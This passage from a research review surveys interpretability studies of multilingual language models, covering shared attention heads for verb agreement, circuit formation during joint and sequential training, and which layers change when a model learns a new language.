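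Convergence on a common design is not enough to explain why one particular head in BLOOM does the same job for English and Chinese. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same head for a given job, and the patching maps for GPT-2 and CPM are in fact quite different.

Similar depth is much weaker evidence. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each from different random starting weights and matched heads between runs by their attention patterns. For most heads, the best match was in the same layer or a nearby one. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of matches within a layer was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5, so the runs converged least in the middle of the network. They may converge even less when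 they differ in more than their starting weights. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a comparison of two code models, reports that both developed circuitry for the same concepts but differed in where and how they organised it.

Models trained separately on different languages can also do the same grammatical task differently. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) studied subject–verb agreement in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They patched one neuron at a time between sentences with singular and plural subjects. The layers used for agreement varied by language in monolingual models but were similar across languages in multilingual models. Training on several languages together therefore seems to add similarity beyond what separately trained models develop. But similar layers did not always contain shared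 neurons, since the overlap between languages was significant for every sentence structure in XGLM, which predicts the next word, but for only a few in multilingual BERT, which fills in blanks.

### An English signal in Spanish sentences

Intervening across languages can show more than comparing where circuits are located. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found that head 7 of layer 13 in Gemma 2B was the attention head with the largest effect on subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish. Its output varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural at the other. Neurons in later MLPs respond to this signal and promote the matching verb forms.

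The researchers estimated the direction from English sentences alone and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, which made the model switch to plural verbs. Subtracting it from the head's output on sentences with plural subjects made the model switch to singular verbs, and the leading predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same. The head therefore has the same function in both languages, and its output has a format that the Spanish part of the computation can use.

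The two languages share only part of the circuit downstream of the head. The MLP in layer 17 contributed much more in Spanish than in English, and one of its neurons promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. As with the past tense in Qwen, the languages share attention heads and differ in late MLPs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar circuits in two other Gemma models, but the evidence covers one model family and two fairly close languages.

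### Agreement in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the forms tested, the verb changes with the person or number of the subject in 24 of the languages, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English falls in between, since only the third person singular differs ("I speak", "she speaks").

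Each prompt has the form "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense:", followed by a pronoun, all in the language under test. Two prompts that differ only in the pronoun form a minimal pair. For the Spanish verb *meter* (to put), the model should continue "tú met" with "es" and "yo met" with "o". The researchers kept only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token, and only prompts that the model completed correctly.

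They then patched one head at a time, copying its output from the "tú" run (the clean run) into the "yo" run (the corrupted run). Let Δ be the model's score for "es" minus its score for "o". The head's minimal-pair recovery, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

(Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted),

with each Δ averaged over 50 prompts. Suppose Δ is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If patching a head raises the corrupted value to −2, its recovery is 2/8, or 0.25. A head that restored the whole preference by itself would score 1.

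Repeating this for every head gives a heatmap with one value per head. Gidi and colleagues compared two languages by calculating the Pearson correlation between the absolute values of their heatmaps, always within one model and for the same change of person or number. The mean correlation was 0.59 over 11,622 comparisons between conjugating languages.

| Forms compared | Spanish example | Mean correlation, patching towards the second form | Mean correlation, patching towards the first form |
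|---|---|---|---|
| First and second person singular | hablo, hablas | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| First and third person singular | hablo, habla | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| First and third person plural | hablamos, hablan | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Third person singular and plural | habla, hablan | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The averages are similar across contrasts, but the overall standard deviation is 0.32, so some pairs of languages must have had little in common. Taking absolute values also discards the direction of each head's effect, so a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another would count as a match.

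### Languages that don't conjugate

Minimal-pair recovery requires two different verb forms, so it doesn't work for Swedish, where "jag talar" (I speak) and "han talar" (he speaks) use the same form. For comparisons that included such languages, Gidi and colleagues measured only how much patching raised the score of the correct form. This broader measure gave lower and more variable similarity among conjugating languages. Even so, in every model family, conjugating languages resembled each other much more than they resembled non-conjugating ones. The non-conjugating languages were not very similar to one another either.

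In all six models, English heatmaps were more similar to those of conjugating languages when the contrast involved the third person singular, which changes the English verb, than when the verb stayed the same. The difference was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smallest in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. It doesn't seem to arise because languages in general agree more on contrasts that change the English verb. The table's values average 0.59 both for the two contrasts that change it and for the two that don't, although these figures use the stricter measure.

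Noise may explain part of the gap. In languages that don't conjugate verbs, the correct verb form is the same after either pronoun, so patching has little to restore and the heatmap may be mostly noise. Noisy heatmaps would correlate poorly with all heatmaps, including one another, which fits the low similarity among the non-conjugating languages. The results are therefore better evidence that the shared heads are related to agreement than that Swedish or Chinese uses different heads for comparable work.

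Gidi and colleagues also found that the important heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in conjugating languages, compared with 18% in non-conjugating languages. For heads that ranked among the top 20 in both of two conjugating languages, the attention profiles had a mean similarity of 0.93. High similarity is easy to get here, because each profile has only three shares (pronoun, infinitive and everything else) and the last one dominates. Even the average profiles of the conjugating and non-conjugating groups have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The English direction that changed Spanish verbs in Gemma is much stronger evidence of a common function.

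In BLOOM-1.7B, similarity between languages tended to rise between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps, so the heads they share were not fully in place from the start. Part of the rise may reflect cleaner heatmaps as the model learned to conjugate. Across five pairs of models, instruction tuning changed similarity only modestly and in no consistent direction.

### How far the agreement result reaches

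The fixed prompt names the required conjugation and always includes the pronoun, which ordinary Spanish or Italian often omits, so the heads may partly belong to a mechanism for completing conjugation tables. Changes of format mattered in tests by Rai and colleagues. Circuits for variants of the indirect-object task, such as versions with two and three people, transferred in both directions for only 3 of 21 pairs. The Gemma experiments used full sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, so two languages can share agreement heads outside a grammar exercise, but nobody has shown this for all 29.

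The study analyzes only correct answers, which makes the heatmaps easier to interpret. But it doesn't show which heads are active when a model gets the verb wrong, and those cases are the most relevant to adaptation.

Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads, not MLPs, which probably makes the languages look more alike than they are. In both Qwen and Gemma 2B, late MLPs contained much of the language-specific machinery. The correlations are evidence of how models carry information about the subject to the place where they choose the verb, but not much evidence of how they produce the verb's ending.

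### The operation matters more than the language

Within these limits, the best predictor of sharing is whether two languages require the same operation. The conjugating group includes Finnish, Hindi and Turkish, which belong to three different language families. It also includes Icelandic, whose close relatives Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are in the other group. Similarity among the conjugating languages was spread broadly across pairs, not just among close relatives. In English and Chinese, which are unrelated, similar heads handled indirect objects, but separate components handled the past tense, which only English marks on the verb.

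Relatedness, the first of the five conditions for reuse, should therefore mean mainly that two languages require similar operations, though family distance may still matter when a model learns its languages one after another. If a mostly English model is further trained on Finnish, its existing heads would be most likely to help with verb agreement, which English marks at least in the third person singular. Most of Finnish's fifteen or so noun cases have no direct counterpart in English, so the model would have less to reuse for them.

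## What happens when a second language arrives late in training?

In continued pretraining, unlike in joint training, the model already has working circuits for the first language when the second is introduced. Joint training is a useful baseline because it shows how languages come to share circuits when none has a head start. Researchers track this process by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

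### Sharing grows during joint training

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts in checkpoints of BLOOM-560M. The researchers took 200 word senses, such as "house" and "earthquake", collected sentences with and without each one, and translated them into BLOOM's other languages. For each language, they scored every MLP neuron by how well its activation predicted whether the concept was present, and kept the 500 best. Early in training, the neurons for the same concept matched only weakly across languages. By step 400,000, two languages shared about a sixth of their 500 on average, compared with less than 1% by chance. The shared neurons were mostly in layers 10 to 17 of 24, and most of the increase came before step 100,000.

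To test what these neurons do, they also gave the model only a start-of-text marker and held the neurons found in Spanish sentences at values typical of the concept. At step 10,000, the model wrote about the concept mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English, so by then the neurons carried the concept without determining which language the model used. Neurons found in Swahili sentences produced little Swahili at any checkpoint, perhaps because the model had learned too little of the language to write it.

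Riemenschneider and Frank explain the change by compression. They hypothesize that a model first represents a concept separately in each language, then has to merge these representations into one because its capacity is limited. Their results support this sequence better than they support limited capacity as the cause. They found the same trend in BLOOM-7B1, which has over twelve times as many parameters as the smaller model, but the checkpoints were too unevenly spaced to show whether the smaller model merged its representations sooner.

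Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, report a result that seems to favour compression, although chance overlap explains part of it. They studied BLOOM models with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. For each language, they found the 50 activation dimensions that best predict a grammatical property such as number or gender. For most of training, these sets overlapped most between languages in the smallest model. But that model also has the fewest dimensions, so more overlap would occur there by chance. Random sets of 50 would overlap by 4.9% on average in its 1,024 dimensions, compared with 3.3% and 2.4% in the larger models' 1,536 and 2,048.

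The overlap seems to matter for behaviour. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages, accuracy was higher for languages that shared more dimensions with English. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model and task.

### Sudden drops and early sharing

Overlap fell almost to nothing at step 600,000 in the 560-million-parameter model and at step 400,000 in the 1.1-billion-parameter model, though it later recovered in the 1.1-billion model. In the largest model it rose steadily, but only four checkpoints were usable. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more likely to pass through poor settings of their weights, but say an error in saving the checkpoints may also explain the drops.

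The second explanation seems at least as likely. The models also got worse in English at both drops, so the problem was not specific to sharing. Some of the released files are certainly faulty. Wang and colleagues found duplicates, and Riemenschneider and Frank left out two BLOOM-560M checkpoints that appeared corrupted. Their series ends at step 400,000, so the checkpoint from step 600,000 was probably one of the two. The drops are therefore poor evidence that small models stop using shared neurons when they run short of capacity.

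The duplicates also affect the Spanish steering experiment, because the BLOOM-560M files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 are identical. Both probably contain the step-10,000 model, since the input language is about as easy to identify from their layers as it is at step 1,000.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a much milder dip in the overlap between languages. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of a BLOOM model with about a billion parameters, using checkpoints from 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training, and estimated how much each feature contributed to correct verb agreement at each checkpoint. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between the ten most important features fell slightly by 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared less, and the features Hindi did share were mostly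 for punctuation and brackets. Hindi's low overlap fits the earlier finding that languages share circuits mainly where they need the same operation, because a Hindi verb can agree with its subject or its object depending on aspect.

Many of the early features in this model, such as a detector for English main verbs, responded to only one language. But a feature for the concept "boss", active in five languages, was as important at 6 billion tokens as at 55 billion, so some sharing between languages may begin very early.

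Activation patching in another model supports the same conclusion. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They averaged the model's activations for a concept such as "mill" as it translated the word between several pairs of languages, then copied the average into a prompt that asked for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". If the model answers "moulin", French for "mill", its French output stage can use a representation built from other languages. For most language pairs, patching worked about as well as asking for the translation directly, or better, even at early checkpoints.

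This need not contradict the BLOOM results. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if its checkpoints are evenly spaced, the first comes after about 150 billion. Most of the merging in BLOOM-560M happened within the first 60 billion. EuroLLM may have gone through a similar stage before its first checkpoint.

### English as a late second language

When a model is trained on two languages together, it can come to use the same neurons for both while its representations of both are still changing. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when one language comes first in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch, each with the 12-layer design of GPT-2, on one of 15 first languages (L1s) and on English as the second language (L2). The L1s ranged from German, Spanish and French to Korean, Turkish and Japanese. They measured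 each L1's syntactic distance from English using databases of grammatical properties such as word order.

Every model trained for 64,000 steps. English was introduced at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000, and from then on each batch mixed English with the first language. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, stayed constant after a short warm-up, so late English text was not disadvantaged by a lower rate. The researchers also removed sentences that mixed languages, including about 48 million from the Indonesian data, because they could teach a model to connect the two languages.

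Later arrival both lengthens the L1's head start and reduces the amount of English. The table gives the approximate number of tokens, assuming mixed batches contained equal amounts of both languages.

| English arrives at step | L1 tokens before English | L1 tokens in total | English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 524 million | 524 million |
| 16,000 | 262 million | 655 million | 393 million |
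| 32,000 | 524 million | 786 million | 262 million |
| 48,000 | 786 million | 918 million | 131 million |

### Helpful and harmful influence

Issam and colleagues tested English grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. For comparison, they trained an English-only model with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for all 64,000 steps. Positive transfer is the share of pairs that the bilingual model gets right and the English-only model gets wrong, and negative transfer is the reverse. If the rates were 6% and 9%, for example, the bilingual model's accuracy would be only 3 percentage points lower, although the two models would differ on 15% of the pairs.

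Two separately trained models would disagree on some pairs even without any influence from an L1, so a rate above zero is not by itself evidence of transfer. The relation between transfer and distance is more informative. The rank correlation between distance and negative transfer was −0.37 (not significant) when English was present from the start and −0.74 when it arrived at step 48,000. (Negative transfer is plotted downwards, so a negative correlation means that more distant languages interfere more.) In their discussion, Issam and colleagues instead give −0.74 for positive transfer and −0.84 for negative transfer. Both versions show a strong relation with distance when English arrives late.

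The influence grew when the researchers primed the model by placing an L1 translation of the acceptable sentence before both English versions. Primes in German, French and Spanish tended to help, while primes in Japanese, Korean and Thai tended to interfere. Summed over the 15 languages, the positive transfer added by priming rose from 1.03 with simultaneous training to 1.16 when English arrived at step 16,000, then slipped to 1.14 at step 48,000. The added negative transfer rose from 1.14 to 1.60, or from about 7.6 to 10.6 percentage points per language. Issam and colleagues conclude that a model must know English reasonably well to benefit from the L1, whereas interference requires only a dominant L1.

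It is less clear that primes work through shared grammar. An L1 sentence with the same kind of grammatical construction but different words helped less than a translation and had almost the same effect as an unrelated one. A translation with its words shuffled preserved positive transfer but greatly increased negative transfer. The benefit of a prime may therefore come largely from its words and meaning.

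### Which neurons English uses

Issam and colleagues looked for syntactic neurons by comparing each unit's activation at the last token of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences, for each grammatical category in BLiMP. They kept the 5% of units in each attention or MLP module that responded most reliably to acceptable sentences, a total of 3,223 units in a model. These units were most common in layers 5 to 7 without a prime, but with a prime most were in layers 10 and 11.

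Their first measure of overlap counts the neurons within a single model that are syntactic for English both with and without an L1 prime. With simultaneous training, this count did not correlate significantly with the L1's distance from English. When English was introduced at step 16,000, the correlation was −0.86, meaning that primes from languages closer to English left more of the usual English neurons in use. When English was introduced at step 48,000, the correlation was only −0.51. Issam and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker English, which left fewer reliable neurons for a prime to activate. With only 15 languages, however, −0.51 is borderline significant, and the difference between the two correlations is uncertain.

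The second measure compares models with different L1s, for instance the English neurons of the German–English model with those of the French–English model. Neurons can be compared by position because all the models started from the same random weights. The researchers compared all 105 pairs of L1s and corrected for the overlap already present in untrained models. The correlation between overlap and the distance between the two L1s was 0.12 (not significant) with simultaneous training and −0.23 when English arrived at step 16,000, and it stayed near −0.23 for later arrivals. With primes, it reached −0.37 at step 48,000. English-only models trained with the different tokenizers showed no significant correlation.

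These correlations are small, and each language appears in 14 of the 105 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the tests probably overstate the significance. The results still suggest that an L1 with a head start influences which neurons the model uses for English. Either of two explanations could produce these correlations. The model may have reused neurons that already handled L1 grammar, which similar L1s should have organised in similar ways. Or it may have avoided those neurons and built parallel circuits for English in the remaining ones, since similar L1s should also leave similar neurons free.

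Neither measure can distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers never used L1 sentences to look for syntactic neurons. Both compare English with English, either in two contexts or in two models.

### What the ablations add

Setting the syntactic neurons to zero lowered accuracy on BLiMP by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for equal numbers of random neurons. The selected neurons therefore contribute to English grammar, though the models kept most of their ability without them. In primed models, disabling neurons that were syntactic both with and without a prime lowered accuracy more than twice as much as disabling the same number that became syntactic only with a prime. This was true for all four arrival times, including simultaneous training, so late arrival does not explain the difference.

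Ablation also helps locate the prime's influence within the model. In models where English arrived late, priming increased the importance of the syntactic attention units more for similar L1s than for distant ones. The correlation with distance reached −0.73 at step 48,000, while MLP units showed no significant correlation. Attention heads must play some role, since they are the only components that move information from the prime to the English sentence. The correlation with distance suggests that this information is useful when the L1 resembles English and harmful when it doesn't.

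Issam and colleagues disabled neurons selected for English and measured only the effect on English, so their ablation test does not show whether the model reuses existing circuits or forms parallel ones.

### Head start, practice and script

One control partly separates the effect of the L1's head start from that of the reduced amount of English. The researchers trained new models on both languages from the beginning, using the same unequal amounts of text as the models in which English arrived at steps 16,000 and 32,000. Positive and negative transfer were both lower than with sequential training, and negative transfer fell more, so the order of the languages matters even when the amounts stay the same. This result covers only transfer rates, and nobody has shown that the neuron correlations would also weaken.

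A second control used a learning rate that declined steadily during training. English had less effect on the weights, and the models learned it less well. Positive transfer fell, while negative transfer stayed about the same on average. This supports the idea that learning English poorly limits the benefit of a related L1, and it may explain the weaker neuron correlation at step 48,000.

Script also affects transfer. Issam and colleagues rewrote the training text of the seven L1s with non-Latin scripts, including Russian, Hindi and Japanese, in Latin letters, and trained new models. Positive transfer rose. Negative transfer rose less, and that rise was not significant. Models may therefore fail to use similarities between languages when different scripts hide them. Like the test of order, this experiment measured transfer but not neuron overlap.

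Late arrival may also matter because long training makes a model worse at learning anything new. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026) tested this by training models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeating the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell. Every copy got the same amount of Vietnamese, so reduced practice cannot explain any decline in learning speed.

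The models with 5 and 12 million parameters learned Vietnamese less efficiently after every further cycle. The 83-million-parameter model started to decline only after the seventh cycle, and the largest model first improved by more than 1.5%. Training on other languages can thus help a model learn a new one at first and hinder it after more cycles, and the decline starts later in larger models.

Issam and colleagues see a parallel with their own findings, but their models had far less training. The 83-million-parameter model, which is about the same size as theirs, had seen 280 billion tokens by the end of its seventh cycle, while their longest head start was less than 1 billion tokens. A general loss of the ability to learn is therefore unlikely to explain their results, and the specific influence of the first language is a more plausible cause.

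### Consequences for the conditions of reuse

Typological distance mattered more in the sequential experiment than in the circuit comparisons of jointly trained models. Distance had no significant relation to either neuron measure when both languages were present from the start, but it did when one had a head start. This may be because a model that learns two languages together can organise itself to suit both, whereas a model that learns one later has to fit it into an organisation that suits the first.

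The effect of the strength of the existing ability is less clear. A stronger L1 seems to influence English more, but that influence can be harmful. Reuse may even cause negative transfer, if the model processes English sentences with a circuit suited to Japanese word order. Poor performance in a new language therefore doesn't show that the model has built separate circuits for it.

L1 text stayed in the mix throughout the experiment, so the results don't cover training on the new language alone. Issam and colleagues argue that crosslinguistic influence is not a by-product of limited capacity, but all their models were the same size, and they would need larger ones to show this. A larger model might use more separate neurons for English, or it might learn English well enough from the same text to make better use of the L1.

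Researchers could test reuse more directly with the existing models. They could find the syntactic neurons in the German-first and Japanese-first models just before English training begins, disable the same neurons at the end of training, and measure grammar in English and the first language. If English reuses the circuits of a related first language, disabling the German neurons should damage English grammar more than disabling the same number of random neurons, and the damage should be smaller in the Japanese-first model.

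## Which layers change when a model learns a new language?

If the three-stage account is right, a model that learns another language needs to learn how to map that language to and from its shared concepts, but the concepts can stay much as they are. Further training should matter mostly in the outer layers. Researchers have tested this prediction in three ways. They measure how far the weights in each layer move during training. They train a few layers and freeze the rest to see which are enough. They also restore some layers of an adapted model to their old weights and measure what the model loses or regains.

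These measures can point to different layers in the same model. The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. The layers that are sufficient when trained alone may not be the ones that unrestricted training would use. Restoring a layer's original weights can hurt performance simply because the layers above it have adjusted to its new output.

### How far the weights move

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5-3B on 200,000 Tibetan texts, then fine-tuned it on 50,000 instructions and translations. (Their abstract names a different model, Qwen3-4B, for the analysis of weights.) For each of 435 components, they calculated the L2 norm of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its entries. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the input, and the output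 head, or unembedding matrix, changed most. The gate matrices of MLPs in the middle-to-late layers, especially layers 21 to 23, changed the next most. During continued pretraining, the median change was 0.89 and the largest was 28.6.

An L2 norm grows with the size of the matrix. If every weight moves equally far, a matrix with 16 times as many entries has four times the norm. The embedding matrix of a small model is much larger than any single matrix inside a layer, which partly explains why its change has the largest norm. Gate matrices all have the same shape, so they can be compared fairly across layers, and they change more in the later layers.

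Chen and colleagues also conclude that the later fine-tuning consolidated the earlier changes, because the sizes of the changes in the two stages had a correlation of nearly 1 across components. But these sizes are norms, which don't measure direction, so the two stages could have changed the same matrices in unrelated directions and still produced this correlation.

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, measured how often each MLP neuron was active in each of 12 languages. They then selected neurons from the 5% whose activity was most concentrated in a few languages, and trained only those neurons, which held between 0.2% and 1% of the model's weights, on up to 100 million tokens of the target language. Each MLP neuron in these models has two sets of input weights (gate and up), which determine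 how active it is, and one set of output weights (down), which determines what it adds to the residual stream. In the later layers, the output weights changed three to five times as much as the input weights. The researchers suggest that the neurons largely keep detecting what they detected before but contribute something different to the output.

The location of these changes is less informative, because most of the selected neurons were in the upper layers and everything else was frozen. The study could not have found large changes in the attention heads or the embeddings. The comparison of input and output weights is more reliable, since each neuron has equally many gate, up and down weights. But its finding conflicts with the Tibetan result, where gate matrices changed more than the other MLP weights. The two studies differ in model, language and training method, so it is hard to say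 why their results differ.

A control in the same study shows that where a model changes may reveal little about where learning has to happen. Gurgurov and colleagues also trained the same number of neurons picked at random from all layers. The table gives averages over the 12 languages for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Original model | Language-specific neurons trained | Random neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
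| Translation into English (BLEU) | 28.8 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 11.6 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Reading comprehension (%) | 66.5 | 66.8 | 59.8 |
| Six general benchmarks (%) | 63.1 | 63.0 | 58.8 |

On BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, training random neurons worked almost as well as training chosen ones. The choice mainly affected how well the model kept its existing abilities. The model can evidently learn to translate better through many different neurons, but changing neurons that serve other purposes damages what it could already do.

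### Training only the outer layers

In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Javanese and Sundanese, unfreezing a different set of its 32 layers in each run. In one series they began with the two layers nearest the input and added two more each time until every layer was trainable. In another they worked back from the output, and in a third they split the trainable layers equally between the two ends. They tested each model on translation of words and sentences, sentiment analysis, and primary-school questions about the two languages.

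For word translation into Javanese or Sundanese, training the ten layers nearest the output gave high accuracy, while training the ten nearest the input gave no improvement. For translation out of these languages, training the early layers soon brought the model close to the performance of full fine-tuning, while training the late layers barely helped until the trainable block grew large enough to include early ones. Sentiment analysis and the school questions, which mostly require comprehension, also improved less when only late layers were trained. Salim and colleagues describe the early layers as specialised for comprehension and the late layers for production.

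The CogSym method trains only the four layers at each end of the model, a quarter of the total, and came within 2 to 3% of full fine-tuning. Word translation got worse as the two blocks of four trainable layers were moved step by step towards the centre, so position mattered and not just the number of layers. With only layers 12 to 19 trainable (counting from 0), the model scored about as badly as it had before training.

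The early-layer runs also trained the embedding matrix, and the late-layer runs also trained the output head, so these two matrices could account for part of the division between comprehension and production. They probably don't explain all of it. Both matrices seem likely to have been trainable in the position test too, though this isn't explicit. If they were, training them along with the central layers was not enough for the model to learn either skill.

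The early and late layers also depend on each other somewhat. When Salim and colleagues trained the late layers first and the early layers afterwards, performance on production tasks dropped by almost 10%, presumably because training the early layers changed the signal that the late layers had learned to use. Production performance dropped very little when they trained the early layers first.

The model was trained once on only 52,000 machine-translated instructions. This is closer to fine-tuning than to large-scale continued pretraining, and small updates favour reuse. But two studies of continued pretraining found similar patterns. *ELO* (2026) compared pairs and triples of trainable layers in a 32-layer Llama 3.1 model. Training the first and last layers worked best, with or without layer 16. Training layers 8 and 24 worked badly, and training layers 1 and 16 helped little, so the last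 layer seems to be necessary in that model. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) found that updating every layer caused the most forgetting for every added language, whatever its script or similarity to the model's existing languages. Training only the layers nearest the input and output balanced learning and forgetting better. Llama and Qwen models trained with LayRA, a low-rank version of this method, learned new languages about as well as those trained with ordinary LoRA but forgot considerably less.

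*Enemray* (Ahmed, 2026) applied the LayRA approach to Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken mainly in Mauritania. Ahmed trained small corrections to the first ten and last two of Gemma 4 E4B's 42 layers, using two passes over about 21 million tokens of text. The embeddings and output head stayed frozen. Ahmed then added 70% of the resulting change to the model's instruction-tuned version and fine-tuned that on conversations. The final model scored 12.6 on a variant of BLEU when translating from English into Hassaniya, up from 8.8 for the original instruction-tuned model, and 29.5 in the other direction, up from 21.9. It kept 95.5% of the original accuracy on school mathematics and 91.3% on a general knowledge test. Its score on a programming test fell from 88.4% to 74.4%, though it reached 87.8% when allowed to reason before answering.

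Enemray shows that a model can learn a new language variety without changing the embeddings, which changed most in the Tibetan study. It is weaker evidence about the middle layers, because the fine-tuning on conversations changed all 42 layers and Ahmed reports no comparison with a model whose continued pretraining had also changed all of them. Hassaniya is also related to Standard Arabic, which Gemma already handled.

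If a model learns Javanese with its middle 24 layers frozen, anything those layers do for Javanese reuses their old weights. But the residual stream can carry information through the middle layers unchanged, so the eight trainable layers, which in Llama 2 contain 256 attention heads and eight MLPs, might hold a separate circuit for Javanese that bypasses the old one. To rule this out, researchers would have to disable heads with a known function in the frozen layers and check whether performance in Javanese drops as much as in English. Even a clear result would not show what a model does when training can change its middle layers.

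### Undoing the changes

Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, started from a model that had been free to change every layer. They gave gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, continued pretraining on 32 languages from five families: Slavic, Germanic, Indic, Austronesian and Romance. They call the result the Dense model, and it is simply one model trained on all the languages jointly. They then moved selected layers part or all of the way back to their original weights. For a group of layers G, the weights became

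θ_G(α) = θ_G⁰ + α(θ_G^joint − θ_G⁰),

where θ_G⁰ are the original weights and θ_G^joint the jointly trained ones. At α = 1 the group keeps everything it learned, at α = 0.25 it keeps a quarter of every change, and at α = 0 it is back where it started. All other layers keep their adapted weights throughout.

The reading comprehension test used multiple-choice questions about short passages in 28 of the languages. As α rose from 0 to 1 for the 19 middle layers, accuracy fell steadily, by 7.7 points in total. So training's changes to the middle layers harmed comprehension, and the adapted outer layers worked better with the original middle layers than with the adapted ones.

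To locate the effect more precisely, Ahuja and Blevins restored six neighbouring layers at a time. They measured translation with ChrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its short sequences of characters with those in a reference translation. They used two languages from each family and translated in both directions. The last two columns of the table average their results over the five families.

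| Layers restored | Comprehension (points) | Translation (ChrF) | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 | −6.4 | −0.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 | −4.5 | −4.0 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 | −23.5 | −13.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 | −7.5 | −8.5 |

The comprehension results mostly fit the idea that the model reuses its middle layers and changes its outer ones, although restoring the first six layers also helped. The translation results appear to contradict it. Restoring layers 10 to 15 improved comprehension the most but made translation worse, which suggests that the model had stored something useful for translation in those layers.

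### Translation and mismatched layers

Splitting the translation results by direction makes this contradiction less clear. Restoring layers 10 to 15 hardly affected translation from English, where the model has to write the new languages. Nearly all of the loss was in translation into English, which requires the same reading skill that the comprehension test measures. It would be odd if restoring these layers made the model better at reading Croatian or Hindi to answer questions but worse at reading them to translate.

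A mismatch between neighbouring layers is a more likely explanation. Perhaps layers 16 to 27 had adapted to the new output of layers 10 to 15 and worked badly with the old output. Restoring only those six layers did harm, but when Ahuja and Blevins restored all 19 middle layers at once, translation into English improved in every family, by between 0.8 and 2.6 ChrF. They measured this on a larger set of languages, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

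The same explanation fits the late layers. Restoring layers 27 to 32 caused more than twice the loss of restoring layers 28 to 33, although the two sets share five layers. In the first case, the last layer kept its adapted weights but received input from layers that had returned to their old ones. The 18.5-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of how much translation ability the model stores in those layers, because part of the loss probably reflects how badly a model works when old and new layers are mixed.

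The original model's translation score is hard to believe as a measure of ability. The original gemma-3-4b scored only 22 ChrF for Russian into English, compared with 57 for the joint model, even though English was its best language on the comprehension test. Ahuja and Blevins could not reproduce the official Gemma evaluation exactly, and they scored only the first line of each answer. They applied this rule to every model, so the comparison is consistent, but a model will also score higher if it only learns to give its translation in the expected format.

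Results for 22 related languages that were not in the training data support this suspicion. Joint training raised translation into English from 31.8 to 51.3 ChrF, while translation from English stayed at about 34. Comprehension fell from 65.2% to 53.0%, and the model became worse at predicting text in every language family, although both should have improved if it had learned to read these languages better. Much of the apparent gain in translation may therefore be a change in how the model answers. Restoring the late layers would undo that change as well, which could explain why it hurt translation into English so badly.

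Training can also change the late layers in harmful ways. A model trained only on the Austronesian languages often produced no translation, leaving 38.9% of its answers empty in one set of tests. Restoring layers 27 to 32 had been the most damaging restoration in the joint model, but here it reduced the share of empty answers to 7.0% and raised the model's score from 29.7 to 40.3 ChrF. It also made the model worse at predicting Austronesian text.

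### The joint model and the family experts

Ahuja and Blevins trained the Austronesian model as one of five family experts, each starting from the original gemma-3-4b and trained on a single language family. The experts lost far less comprehension than the joint model. The table compares them. Perplexity measures how well each model predicts text in the training languages (lower is better).

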